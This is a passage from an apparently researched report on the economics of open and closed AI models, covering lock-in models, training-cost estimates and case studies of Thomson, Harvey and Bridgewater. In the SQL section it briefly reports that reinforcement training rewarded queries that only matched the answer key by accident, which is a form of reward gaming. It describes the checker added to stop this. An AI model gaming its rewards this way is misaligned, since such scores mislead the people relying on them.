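Xu and colleagues also consider a rule that forces full openness. Under this rule the incumbent can no longer keep the deployer, so it has no reason to offer a low introductory fee. In the illustration, a Dominate developer would raise its fee from 0.5 to 2.5. Xu and colleagues call the result an "openness trap" if the harm from less adaptation in the first period exceeds the benefit of easier switching in the second. With these numbers, the trap arises only when k is between about 0.257 and the model's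 upper limit of 0.267. For lower k, the rule does no harm and often helps.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that the two models are equally capable, the entrant's fee is fixed, and the deployer ignores the future when it decides how much to adapt. A deployer that anticipated lock-in might spread its work over two models. The most important restriction is that the deployer rents the model from its developer. Xu and colleagues have in mind services like Alibaba's paid hosting of its Qwen models, and they leave out companies that run the weights themselves or hire another host. Those alternatives would limit the high fee in Harvest and Defend, so the results apply better to rented models than to downloaded ones. Xu and colleagues also do not estimate k, but they propose measuring it by giving similar teams different amounts of experience with one model, then comparing what it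 costs them to adapt that model and a rival to new tasks.

### Why developers release open models

The price cap lasts only as long as somebody keeps releasing good open models. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) extends the fine-tuning game by letting the developer choose how open to be. Opening a model lowers the specialist's cost of improving it but makes the specialist pay to run it. The developer loses licence revenue and gains reputation. A developer with a weak model often does best by opening it at least partly, because the model needs the specialist's improvements to be worth selling. A developer whose model is strong enough to sell as it is generally prefers to keep it closed.

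If that is right, open models will tend to come from developers that are behind, and a developer that catches up will have a reason to stop releasing them. Meta's history loosely fits this prediction. Xu and colleagues note that Meta made its Llama weights widely available through 2025 but released Muse Spark in 2026 without downloadable weights. This change could have many other causes.

In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) tracked 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Qwen and OpenAI between July 2023 and October 2025 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They counted how many developers built on each model each month, and scored each model's openness from 0 to 1 by averaging six items, including its licence, its training data and how freely others could adapt it.

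More open models attracted more developers, but the effect was weaker for more capable models. The estimated effect of openness on adoption is 6.45 − 14.92q, where q is a capability score between 0 and 1. The effect is strongly positive for the median observation, which has a score of 0.17. It reaches zero at about 0.43 and is negative for the most capable models in the sample, which score up to 0.58. Jamison and Yu suggest this is because large models are too expensive for many developers to run themselves, though they did not test this explanation.

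They then asked why developers are as open as they are. In their model, a developer keeps opening up until the cost of a little more openness equals the benefit. Part of the benefit is immediate, because more companies adopt the model and some of them buy related services such as hosting. The rest comes later, when companies that adapt the model publish training recipes, data and bug reports, which the developer can use to improve its next model and so attract more adopters. Jamison and Yu found that 100 additional downstream developers were associated with a score about 0.05 higher for the next model, a large difference on a scale where the median is 0.17.

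They estimate that the immediate benefits covered less than half the cost of openness, and infer that developers accept a short-term loss to build a community around their models and improve the next generation. Only Qwen, of the four main developers, had a clearly measurable short-term gain.

This inference is weaker than it sounds because nobody can observe the cost of openness directly. Jamison and Yu estimated it by assuming that each adopter was worth 2.5 units to the developer and finding the costs that best explained the openness they saw. Holding those costs fixed, they then estimated the value of an adopter and got 0.03, about one-eightieth of what they had assumed. They considered repeating the two steps until the figures agreed, but the calculation was unstable. The large long-term benefit is therefore partly whatever the assumed costs left unexplained, and it may also reflect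 other motives, such as undercutting a closed rival.

All 95 models in the sample have downloadable weights, so they differ in openness on matters such as licences and disclosure of training data. The results may help explain why one developer publishes more than another, but not why a developer releases weights at all, which is the decision the price cap depends on.

### When adapting firms compete with one another

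A company that adapts a model may also face rivals doing the same. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, model two firms that adapt one provider's closed model on the provider's servers. Their example is Harvey and Thomson Reuters, which both sell legal assistants based on OpenAI models. The provider moves first and sets a training fee, charged on the amount of data, and an inference fee, charged on use. The firms then choose how much data to train on, see the quality of each other's products and set their prices. Each firm's profit is

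(price − inference fee) × sales − training fee × data − h × data²

where the last term is the cost of preparing the data, which rises steeply with the amount. More data makes a better product, and customers respond to both price and quality. The main results are these:

| Change | Provider's profit | Adapting firms' profits | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiercer competition on quality | Rises | Fall | Gain |
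| Fiercer competition on price | Rises, unless quality competition is strong | May rise or fall | Gain if computing or data preparation is costly, otherwise lose |
| Cheaper computing | Rises | Fall if computing starts out costly, otherwise rise | Gain |

Price competition can hurt customers because thinner margins give firms less reason to improve their products. The provider partly offsets this by cutting its training fee, which can also leave the firms with higher profits.

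The result most relevant to specialisation is that when cheaper computing lowers the cost of training, both firms train on more data and neither gets ahead. They spend more on preparing data, and because the better products attract more use, the provider can raise its inference fee. Adaptation spreads and products improve, but the adapting firms may earn less. Tsoy finds a similar race, in which competing firms spend more on their own training than would maximise the industry's total profit.

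For the insurer, by contrast, cheaper adaptation lowered the closed developer's fee. The results differ because the insurer adapts an alternative to the closed model, while the firms in Qian and colleagues' analysis adapt the provider's own model and cannot take their data elsewhere. Cheaper adaptation therefore strengthens a closed developer when customers adapt its model, but weakens it when they adapt another developer's. OpenAI is now winding down the self-serve fine-tuning that Qian and colleagues describe, so their analysis best fits vendors, such as Amazon, that still train their own closed models on customers' data.

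### Rival base models and suppliers that enter the market

In all these games, a developer's power depends on what its customers could do without it, and most of the games give customers very little choice. The models by Qian and colleagues, Laufer and colleagues, and Qiu and colleagues each have a single developer, as does Tsoy's main model. Xu and colleagues include two developers but fix the second one's fee. Real customers can often choose among several closed and several open models. Competition among closed developers would push fees below the cap. A second open model as good as the first would keep the cap in place if the first developer stopped releasing weights, but would not lower the cap.

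The games also barely cover a developer that enters its customers' market, as some frontier developers have begun to do. Xu and colleagues come closest by modelling a merger between the incumbent and the deployer. The merged company no longer charges itself a fee, so it adapts the model more, but it gives up the chance to use the entrant's model. Customers gain if model-specific learning is strong and can lose if it is weak. But the game has only one deployer, so the merger leaves no independent firm for the developer to put at a disadvantage.

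Another invented example shows what is missing. Suppose a firm sells claims-handling software built on a closed model, with the same figures as the large insurer: a cap of $300,000, a cost to the developer of $100,000 and an agreed fee of $200,000. The developer then launches its own claims software, so supplying the firm also costs the developer $250,000 a year in lost profit on that product. The developer now needs at least $350,000, which is above the cap, so they cannot agree on a fee. If the firm's sales hold up, it can switch to an adapted open model and be $100,000 a year worse off. Without a usable open model, it would lose the full $800,000 a year it had been gaining from the deal.

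## What it costs to train a model and to adapt one

Much of the economic argument depends on two costs, F for building a base model and A for adapting one. Companies count each cost either narrowly, as the final training run that produces the released model, or widely, as the whole programme, including failed experiments, data preparation, testing and staff. Comparing a wide count with a narrow one is misleading. For example, OpenAI's research computing in 2024 cost about 11,000 times as much as the final run of Thomson, a legal model that the publisher Thomson Reuters launched in 2026. The ratio is in the hundreds if we compare two final runs or two whole programmes.

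### A frontier training run in dollars

Developers measure training in operations, each a single addition or multiplication, but they rarely publish the totals. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish then confirmed that the count includes post-training, as backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In a reply to the post, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more, and works through a case in which one of them took 3 × 10²⁶.

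To turn operations into money, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, use this formula:

GPU-hours = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)

cost = GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour

Most developers train their models on chips called GPUs. A GPU's peak speed is the most operations it can do per second, and its utilisation is the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice. Utilisation is low because chips spend a lot of time waiting for data and for one another. Denain and Wu assume Nvidia's H800 chip, with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent in pre-training, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. For a run of 10²⁶ operations, those assumptions give the following results. The middle column uses the midpoint of each range.

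| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 35% | 25% | 15% |
| GPU-hours | 80 million | 112 million | 187 million |
| Price per GPU-hour | $1.50 | $2.25 | $3.00 |
| Cost of the run | $120 million | $253 million | $562 million |

In the middle case, a developer would need about 52,000 of these chips for 90 days.

Reinforcement learning would raise the cost, because the model has to write out long attempts before it can learn from them, and chips do that less efficiently. If 30 per cent of the operations went into reinforcement learning at a utilisation of 10 per cent, the middle estimate would rise to about $370 million. Anthropic's chips and prices will also differ, since Nvidia made the H800 for Chinese customers. The calculation therefore gives only an order of magnitude, a few hundred million dollars for a model at the limit of 10²⁶ operations. Many of the models cost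 less, since Anthropic says that in many cases it used "considerably less" than that. A model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly $760 million on the middle assumptions.

### The research behind the final run

Before a final training run, a developer tests ideas at small scale, generates training data and trains models that it never releases. Epoch AI calls some of these experiments "derisking runs" and leaves them out of its estimates of what final runs cost. Denain and Wu compared final runs with all research computing at three companies. They estimated OpenAI's total from reports of its spending. MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, disclosed their totals when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

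| | Period of spending | Research computing | Final runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | about $480 million | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | about $27 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | about $32 million | 22.6% |

Each row covers all the models a company released over about a year. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run may have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, the share falls to about 12 per cent. That figure is probably a little too low, because the total still includes the research for those models.

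On these ratios, a research budget is about 4 to 10 times the cost of the final runs it supports. A $250 million run would then be part of a budget of $1.1 billion to $2.6 billion, though some of that research would also benefit other models.

These ratios may have shifted since, because spending has grown so fast. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). It spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, against $433 million in all of 2023, as Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. These totals include the computing that serves customers, so they are not the cost of training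 a model. At $250 million, a run at the 10²⁶ limit would cost just over 1 per cent of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026.

A company that starts from an open-weight model avoids the experiments as well as the final run, because someone else has already found out which methods work. F is therefore several times larger than the usual estimates of "training cost" suggest, and so is the saving. Denain and Wu expected companies that train from scratch behind the frontier to need fewer experiments too, because they can learn from published papers, rumours or the leaders' own models. MiniMax's high share fits that expectation but Z.ai's share does not, and Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three companies.

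### How Thomson Reuters built its model

Thomson Reuters' model, Thomson, is the best-documented case of a company adapting a large model in depth for its own sector. The company owns the legal database Westlaw, the tax service Checkpoint and the news agency Reuters, and it sells a legal assistant called CoCounsel. According to the technical report *Thomson*, by Chen, Parker and colleagues, the company started from Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Qwen model has 397 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion per token.

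Training had three stages. In the first, a laboratory that Thomson Reuters runs with Imperial College London trained the model on contrasting examples to change its values, including how it handles political subjects. The laboratory named the result Snowdon. The second stage was continued pre-training on a mixture of legal, regulatory, news and other text, which Lorica puts at 200 billion tokens. In the third stage, post-training, the model practised research tasks with the company's own search tools and was rewarded for citing sources that supported its claims.

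Chen and colleagues updated all the model's weights. According to Lorica, Thomson Reuters had begun with commercial models and fairly simple LoRA training, which improved the targeted tasks but damaged other abilities. The team also avoided large-scale distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, because the resulting model seldom surpasses the stronger one.

Thomson's team never had more than 368 of Nvidia's B200 chips at once, and the final run of the large model took three weeks. If all 368 ran without a break, the run used about 185,000 GPU-hours. Thomson puts the cost at under $450,000, or about $2.43 per GPU-hour on that assumption, which is a plausible price. The final run cost about 1/560 of the $250 million estimated for a frontier run. Depending on the assumptions behind the frontier estimate, that fraction ranges from 1/270 to 1/1,250.

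The second stage shows why the run was so cheap. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so 200 billion tokens and 17 billion active parameters require about 2 × 10²² operations, or one five-thousandth of 10²⁶. Even on the older H800 chips at 25 per cent utilisation, this stage would take only about 23,000 GPU-hours. Most of the 185,000 GPU-hours must have gone on other stages or been lost to inefficiency, and reinforcement learning is the most likely source of both.

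### What the other $39.5 million paid for

Thomson Reuters says the whole programme cost about $40 million over two years, roughly 90 times the cost of the final training run. Chen and colleagues say this covered staff, computing, pay for legal and tax experts, and payments to outside vendors, but they do not give an amount for each. Most of the money went on research, infrastructure and experiments that the company can reuse.

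The core team had about 30 scientists and engineers. If each cost $300,000 a year in pay and overheads (a modest assumption for AI researchers), the team alone would cost $18 million over two years. It also repeated much of its work. Joel Hron, the company's chief technology officer, told the legal technology site LawNext that the team had changed its base model close to half a dozen times as better open models appeared. The team took three months to go from its first experiments with Qwen3.5-397B to finished models.

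Preparing data was another large job. As Kardos-Nyheim (2026) explains in *How we built Thomson*, staff had to find material across a very large archive, check the company's rights to it, clean it, remove duplicates and test which parts improved the model. By launch they had used less than a tenth of the company's content.

Partner-level lawyers then spent months working full-time on marking schemes for the hardest research questions the team could devise. A good answer might need fifteen elements, where a plausible one would have only nine. Other qualified lawyers spent thousands of hours choosing the better of two answers, and they often disagreed for good reasons. Kardos-Nyheim cites LEXam, a legal reasoning test, in which three experts marked the same answers out of ten and their scores deviated by almost two points on average. A model trained on such marks learns a blend of incompatible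 standards, so the company also had to pay to check whether experts agreed and to rewrite unclear instructions.

Kardos-Nyheim concludes that compute "is not the binding constraint" and that the scarce inputs are the archive and the people who can judge the work. The accounts support this conclusion, though it is convenient for a company that sells access to both. The final run was about 1 per cent of the programme's cost, while final runs were 10 to 23 per cent of research computing at the three developers in Denain and Wu's analysis. These percentages are not strictly comparable, because only Thomson's total includes salaries.

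Another company might not be able to repeat the work for $40 million. Thomson Reuters already had several trillion tokens of edited content, working search products and more than 3,000 legal and tax experts. The published components also do not list the price of Safe Sign, the start-up Thomson Reuters bought in August 2024, whose staff became its research team. But a second company could start from better base models and copy published methods.

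The Thomson programme cost about $20 million a year. OpenAI spent 250 times that on research computing alone in 2024, but MiniMax and Z.ai, which train their models from scratch, spent only 7 and 11 times as much on research computing as Thomson cost in total. Including salaries at MiniMax and Z.ai would widen the gap, but each company also produced several models with its budget. Deep adaptation costs far less than competing at the frontier, and perhaps a tenth or a twentieth as much as running a small developer some way behind it.

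### What the programme bought

Chen and colleagues tested Thomson, its base model and eight others on the same tasks. The overall score is a simple average over 24 tests, most of them concerned with law or general ability. A selection of the results, in per cent:

| | Qwen3.5 (base) | Snowdon | Thomson | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 73.0 | 73.6 | 78.5 | 79.5 |
| Law (average of ten tests) | 73.3 | 72.7 | 78.4 | 78.3 |
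| Long documents | 53.0 | 74.6 | 75.3 | 75.2 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 85.3 | 97.3 | 82.8 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 | 57.4 |
| Robustness (a safety test) | 66.7 | 42.2 | 60.3 | 78.2 |

Thomson scored 5.5 points higher than its base model and came within one point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, the best performer in the comparison. But just over half of that gain comes from two of the 24 tests, political neutrality and long documents. Without the neutrality test, Thomson leads its base by 3.7 points and trails Opus 4.8 by 1.7. Most of the improvement on the neutrality and long-document tests had already appeared in Snowdon, before the company trained the model on any of its legal archive.

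The law scores are better evidence for specialisation. Snowdon was slightly worse at law than the original Qwen model, and the later stages raised its average by almost six points, to the level of Opus 4.8. The largest gain was on a set of long legal assignments devised by Harvey, another legal software company, where Thomson scored 85.7 and the base 70.6. So the domain training did improve performance in the company's own field, although the headline average makes its effect look larger than it was.

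Chen and colleagues' claim that their method almost completely eliminated forgetting is roughly true of mathematics, where the score fell by less than a point. But the coding score fell by 4 points and now trails Opus 4.8's by more than 17, while factual accuracy fell by 2.5 and robustness by 6.4. A law firm may not mind the loss in coding, but the loss in robustness is a bigger problem for a product sold on its reliability.

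The main table also leaves out two stronger models, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The company had some results for both, since they appear in a chart of cost against performance on two sets of legal tasks. Coming within a point of Opus 4.8 therefore means performing close to the level of a strong commercial model, but the table doesn't show the distance to the best models of August 2026.

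Thomson Reuters also released a smaller version, built on Qwen3.6-35B. It averaged 74.6, compared with 71.7 for its base model, and scored higher than the unadapted 397-billion-parameter model. The settings may have differed between the two sets of tests, but if the result holds, a company could get similar quality from a model with less than a tenth of the parameters, reducing the cost of the hardware needed to run it.

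Thomson handles 5 to 10 per cent of inference in CoCounsel, Hron told Lorica in October 2026, and he expects that share to grow. It mainly reviews large batches of documents, such as the contracts of a company that is up for sale. It is the default model for that feature, but customers' administrators can switch to another. For now, the $40 million has given Thomson Reuters its own model for a large routine task, and the company still buys or rents models for other work. CoCounsel uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as well, and Thomson Reuters (2026) says that it will remain "multi-model by design".

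### Tenet and the cheaper routes

Harvey instead built Tenet, its first adapted open-weight model, by training a rank-64 LoRA correction on Kimi K3, a very large model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The training used reinforcement learning on about 1,750 simulated legal assignments. In each one, the model received a short request and a folder of client documents, searched the documents, and wrote up its work. Another model then marked the result against an expert's list of requirements, which had 50 items on average. A single attempt could take more than 1,000 steps and hundreds of thousands of tokens.

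Harvey used about 150 of Nvidia's B300 chips over two months. It has not published the cost, but if the chips ran continuously for 60 days, the computing comes to

150 × 24 × 60 = 216,000 GPU-hours

At an assumed price of $3 to $6 an hour, that would be about $650,000 to $1.3 million. The true figure would be lower if the chips were idle part of the time. The estimate leaves out the cost of Harvey's researchers and of the experts who wrote and checked the assignments, as well as the fees of Harvey's partner Fireworks, which supplied the training system.

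Tenet probably needed more computing than Thomson's final run, even though LoRA trains only a small fraction of the parameters. LoRA saves memory, but it doesn't reduce the computing needed to generate thousands of very long attempts. The number of parameters a company trains is therefore a poor guide to its costs when it uses reinforcement learning on long tasks.

At the low end of the range, the computing can cost very little. Cisco continued training Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, on billions of tokens of cybersecurity text. If it used 5 billion, the same rule of six operations per parameter per token gives 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 270 hours on one H800. At $2.25 an hour, that is roughly $600, though collecting and cleaning the text would have cost far more.

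Lorica describes two other economical approaches. C3 AI, a business software company, needed a model that could work with the company's own programming system, which appears nowhere in public training data. With retrieval alone, only 11 per cent of answers passed its internal coding tests. Frontier models with tools and several rounds of work reached about 60 per cent but took around two minutes to respond. C3 AI therefore used a small data-science group to train its own models, and has repeated the process over five generations of base model. The discussion site Reddit avoided building training infrastructure by using Amazon's Nova Forge, which costs $100,000 a year according to a December 2025 CNBC report that Lorica cites. Reddit reports that its new model misses fewer threats and has replaced several older models.

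### When adaptation pays for itself

Whether any of this saves money depends on how much work the model does and how often the company has to start again. In an invented example, a company pays 10 cents to check each document with a closed model and 1 cent with an adapted open model, so the saving per document, s, is 9 cents. The tenfold difference in price is realistic for some work, since Harvey reports that a model it trained to extract facts from large sets of documents costs about one-tenth as much per answer.

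Against that stand three costs. Building the data, tests and training system costs B = $600,000, which the company spreads over Y = 3 years. Moving to a new base model costs R = $150,000 for retraining and retesting, and the company does this g = 2 times a year. Upkeep, M, costs $40,000 a year. The company breaks even at a yearly volume of

Q = (B/Y + gR + M) / s

which here is $540,000 ÷ $0.09, or 6 million documents. The result is quite sensitive to the assumptions:

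| Assumption changed | Break-even volume per year |
|---|---|
| None | 6.0 million |
| Company never changes its base model | 2.7 million |
| One new base model a year | 4.3 million |
| Four new base models a year | 9.3 million |
| Closed model's price halves | 13.5 million |
| Adapted model makes one more error per 100 documents, at $5 each to correct | 13.5 million |

Repeating the work is the largest of the three costs in the original case. If the company doesn't repeat it, its model stays the same while the closed models improve. A fall in the closed model's price or a slightly higher error rate hurts the company even more, and it can't fully control either.

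The calculation also overstates the savings from adaptation if the company could have used the open model as it was. Most of the fall from 10 cents to 1 cent may come from the low price of open models. If the unadapted model does the job well enough but costs 2 cents because it writes longer answers, adaptation saves only 1 cent per document, and the break-even volume rises to 54 million. Harvey attributes its lower costs partly to cheap open models and partly to training that rewards shorter work, and only the savings from training are due to adaptation. A company should therefore test the unadapted model first, and pay for training only if that model falls short or the volume is enormous.

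The same arithmetic indicates the scale that Thomson requires. Harvey's document-review product accepts up to 10,000 documents at a time. With 20 questions per document, a review of that size needs 200,000 answers, so saving 9 cents an answer would save $18,000. Recovering $40 million would take about 2,200 such reviews, before any spending on the next base model. A company that sells to law firms in many countries could reach that figure, but a single law firm almost certainly could not.

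This calculation leaves out some benefits, including confidentiality and bargaining power over closed developers. For Thomson Reuters, even a small discount on the other 90 per cent or more of CoCounsel's inference could be worth having. Where the adapted model outperforms anything on sale, as C3 AI found with its own programming system, the higher quality may matter more than the price per task.

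### Which firms can afford which depth

Almost any organisation can afford prompting and retrieval, and the computing for a small LoRA or a small continued pre-training run costs less than a month of an engineer's time. The limit for smaller firms is the yearly cost of people, tests and retraining, which came to $540,000 in the example. That expense makes sense for an insurer, bank or software company with millions of similar documents to process, but for hardly any company with a few thousand. Managed services such as Nova Forge lower the cost of getting started, but they don't supply the experts who can tell whether the model has improved.

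Training a very large open model with reinforcement learning, as Harvey did, costs around a million dollars in computing for one serious attempt, and also requires specialist researchers and expert-written tasks. Well-funded software companies and large corporations can afford this. Most professional firms could afford it once, but would struggle to repeat it for each new base model.

A programme like Thomson's costs about $20 million a year, or 1 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of $2 billion. Thousands of companies worldwide are that large, but far fewer also own a big archive of expert material and employ the people who wrote it. Training competitive models from scratch starts at well over $100 million a year in computing alone, judging by MiniMax and Z.ai, and runs to billions at the frontier.

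Smaller firms can still buy a deeply adapted model, since a vendor can divide the fixed cost among its customers. LawNext reports that Thomson Reuters has begun talks with large law firms about licensing its Thomson model directly, and that some want to train it further on their own documents. Those firms would get a specialised model for a small part of what it cost to build, but Thomson Reuters would set the price and they would depend on it for the next version.

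## Tests of adapted models against frontier models

A company that pays to adapt a model hopes the result will do the company's work better than a frontier model, or nearly as well for much less money. Bridgewater, Harvey and others have tested whether this happens and report that it does. Most of these tests come from the company that trained the model or from a vendor that helped, so how the comparison was run matters as much as the scores.

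### What a fair test needs

A fair test uses held-out tasks, which the developers did not use to train the model or to choose which version to publish. Otherwise, the model may reproduce answers from its training data. And if a team trains twenty versions and publishes the one with the highest test score, that score is partly due to luck.

A fair test puts as much effort into setting up the rival model as the adapted one. A model's score depends on its instructions, its tools and its harness, the program that runs it step by step. Harvey found that its own harness raised the unadapted Kimi K3 from 58.8 to 67.5 per cent on the corporate-law part of APEX Agents, a test of long professional tasks. A company that gives its own model the better harness may credit training with a gain that came from the harness.

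The frontier model used for comparison should also be one that a customer would buy today, and someone with no stake in the result should do the grading. In tests of long written work, a language model usually grades the work against an expert's list of requirements. If training rewarded the adapted model for satisfying similar lists, it may have learned to meet such requirements better than it meets clients' needs.

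To find out what the training achieved, testers need to run the base model under the same conditions. They also need enough tasks. If a model passes a share p of n tasks, the standard error of that share, which measures how far luck is likely to have moved it, is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

With 100 tasks and a pass rate of 15 per cent, the standard error is about 3.6 percentage points, so the model's true rate could easily be between 8 and 22 per cent.

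### Sorting documents at Bridgewater

The clearest win for an adapted model comes from the hedge fund Bridgewater. Its June 2026 paper, *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, covers six tasks in which analysts filter and interpret financial documents. One is to judge whether a news article matters to an investor. The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* reports that the firm's investors dismissed a headline about Donald Trump's claim to Greenland but flagged a threat of new tariffs on China. They found such judgments trivial to make but very hard to explain.

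Bridgewater worked hard to improve the rival models' results. Versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT averaged about 50 per cent accuracy when the prompt only stated the task. The firm's experts then wrote fuller instructions and recast some of the questions. For example, they asked the models to separate articles that were relevant and interesting from those that were relevant but dull, such as news of a small company's share listing. Accuracy rose to the mid-70s, and automatic methods for improving prompts did not raise it further. The best frontier model reached 78.2 per cent, just short of the 80 per cent that investors wanted from a system they would use every day.

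Bridgewater first bought labels for its own model from vendors whose staff were not investment experts. Models trained on those labels did badly because many of the labels were wrong, and having experts redo them all would have cost too much. Bridgewater therefore trained a model on the flawed labels and used it to relabel the same documents. If the new label differed from the original, either the document was hard or the original label was wrong, so Bridgewater sent only those documents to the experts.

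This method finds scattered mistakes better than consistent ones. If the vendors' staff always misjudged one kind of article, the model would learn the same misjudgement and the method would not flag it. But Bridgewater used the method only to clean its training data, and measured the results on a held-out test set.

Bridgewater started with Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B, which scored 44.8 per cent before this training. It trained the model by reinforcement learning on Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker service, and settling on a method took several attempts. Switching tasks between batches improved accuracy by 12.1 per cent over mixing tasks within each batch. Penalising the model for drifting too far from a "teacher", an earlier version of itself, also helped. Every 20 steps, the current version replaced the teacher only if it had just achieved its best score yet on validation data.

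The finished model reached 84.7 per cent, which reduces errors by almost a third:

best frontier model: 100 − 78.2 = 21.8 errors per 100 documents

adapted model: 100 − 84.7 = 15.3 errors per 100 documents

reduction: (21.8 − 15.3) / 21.8 = 29.8 per cent

If the test set had more than about 270 documents, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to luck. The adapted model also cost 13.8 times less to run per task, because it is smaller. Such savings often come mostly from using a cheap open model, but here the training was probably essential, since few firms would accept the unadapted model, which mislabelled more than half of its documents. Better instructions might have improved the unadapted Qwen model somewhat, as they did the frontier models.

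The Decoder points out that the comparison isn't truly independent, because both companies have something to sell. The frontier models in the comparison may also not have been the latest. Bridgewater discusses no model newer than GPT-5.4, and Harvey was already testing GPT-5.5 in May.

A more serious limitation is that an answer counted as right if Bridgewater's investors agreed with it, so the test measures agreement with one firm's judgement. Bridgewater wants that from the model, but it doesn't show that the model understands finance better than Claude or GPT does. It would help to know how often two of the investors agree with each other, since no model can be expected to do much better than that.

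Bridgewater also doesn't report a test in which a frontier model could look up similar documents that the experts had already labelled. That would have been the fairest comparison, because both models would have had access to the same private knowledge.

### Turning questions into database queries

A second Bridgewater study concerns a task where the right answer depends much less on taste. In *Putting Task Expertise into RL*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 to turn plain-English questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases.

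Much of the work went into the data. The team checked 2,500 training examples from BIRD, a widely used collection of such questions, and found mistakes in more than half of the reference queries. OpenAI's o3 model served as a first checker alongside a human expert, and a second expert then reviewed the proposed corrections. About nine in ten of the errors o3 flagged were real, but it caught only 24.5 per cent of the errors that people found.

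The team also changed how training rewarded the model. The usual method gives full reward to any query that returns the same result as the reference query on one database, and a wrong query can do that by accident. In one example, a query averaged the prices of single items instead of whole orders, and got the right result only because every order in that database contained one item. In a pilot run, 32.8 per cent of the rewards went to queries that were not fully equivalent to the reference query. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a program that tests whether the two queries would also return the same result on other databases, and cut the reward when they would not. Further rules penalised the model for ignoring definitions supplied with the question.

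Clean data alone brought the adapted model's accuracy to 88.55 per cent, and the new rewards raised it to 91.37 per cent at 3.5 cents a question. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra scored in the mid-80s. Taking the most common result from 16 answers to each question raised the adapted model's accuracy to 92.97 per cent at 56 cents a question, which was 12 to 15 per cent of what the two frontier models cost.

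Zhu and colleagues describe the model's score as passing the human score of 92.96 per cent. The lead of a hundredth of a percentage point is too small to matter, and the human score comes from the original benchmark while the model's comes from a corrected version.

Those corrections are also the main reason for caution. The company Arcwise had already cleaned the test questions, and a second pass by Zhu and colleagues brought the share found to have errors to 52.8 per cent. The test did need correcting, but the team that trained the model helped to decide what counted as correct, and it may have settled some ambiguous questions in line with its own training data.

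On two harder benchmarks that the team did not alter, a Qwen model trained on the corrected data did 12 and 14 per cent better than the same model trained on the original data. This suggests that clean data helps, but it is not a comparison with frontier models.

Even with these doubts, the two studies make a good case that an adapted open model can beat frontier models on a narrow task with a reliable answer key, at a fraction of the price. The scarce resource in both was expert time spent correcting labels.

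### Searching one firm's records

Comparing a small model trained on a firm's records with a frontier model that can search them would settle the private-data argument, and Harvey has come close to running that test. Harvey and its partner Engram trained Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, on about 100 million tokens of client files. The model explored the files, condensed them into a million tokens of structured notes, and then trained on data it had generated.

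An untrained model tends to search the whole archive again each time a lawyer asks for a relevant precedent. Training cut the tokens used in completed tasks by 58 per cent and raised the share of requirements met by more than 15 per cent. Harvey reports that the trained model was competitive with leading frontier models and cost 90 per cent less per query.

That supports the private-data argument on price, but it doesn't show that a firm's data can produce a model that frontier developers can't match. The client files were also synthetic. A real firm's files would change every day, so the model would have to be trained on them repeatedly, while a search system can use a new document at once.

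Harvey also tried training on a much larger job, reviewing the documents of a company up for sale, where one task can involve 80 million tokens. No frontier model or standard coding agent met more than 43.8 per cent of the requirements. Harvey then built a harness in which a lead model delegates reading to helpers. The open model GLM-5.2 scored 46.1 per cent in that harness before training and 60.1 per cent after it. The 14-point gain from training is a like-for-like comparison, but the 16-point lead over frontier models may partly reflect the new harness if those models were tested without it.

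### Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark

In May 2026, Harvey released the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) to test larger parts of a professional's job than sorting documents or writing queries. A task might be to read a folder of contracts and write a report on which ones a takeover would affect. The public version has 1,250 tasks in 24 areas of law and more than 75,000 requirements, or about 60 per task.

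LAB counts a task as passed only if the work meets every requirement. Fireworks, Harvey's training partner, defends this rule by arguing that a report catching eight of ten risks is materially incomplete and shouldn't count as 80 per cent useful. Under this rule, a small improvement in thoroughness can produce a large rise in the score. If a model had a 96 per cent chance of meeting each of a task's 60 requirements, and its misses were unrelated, it would pass about 9 per cent of such tasks (0.96⁶⁰). At 98 per cent, it would pass about 30 per cent. Real misses cluster in the harder tasks, so actual pass rates are higher than this formula predicts, but they are still sensitive to small improvements.

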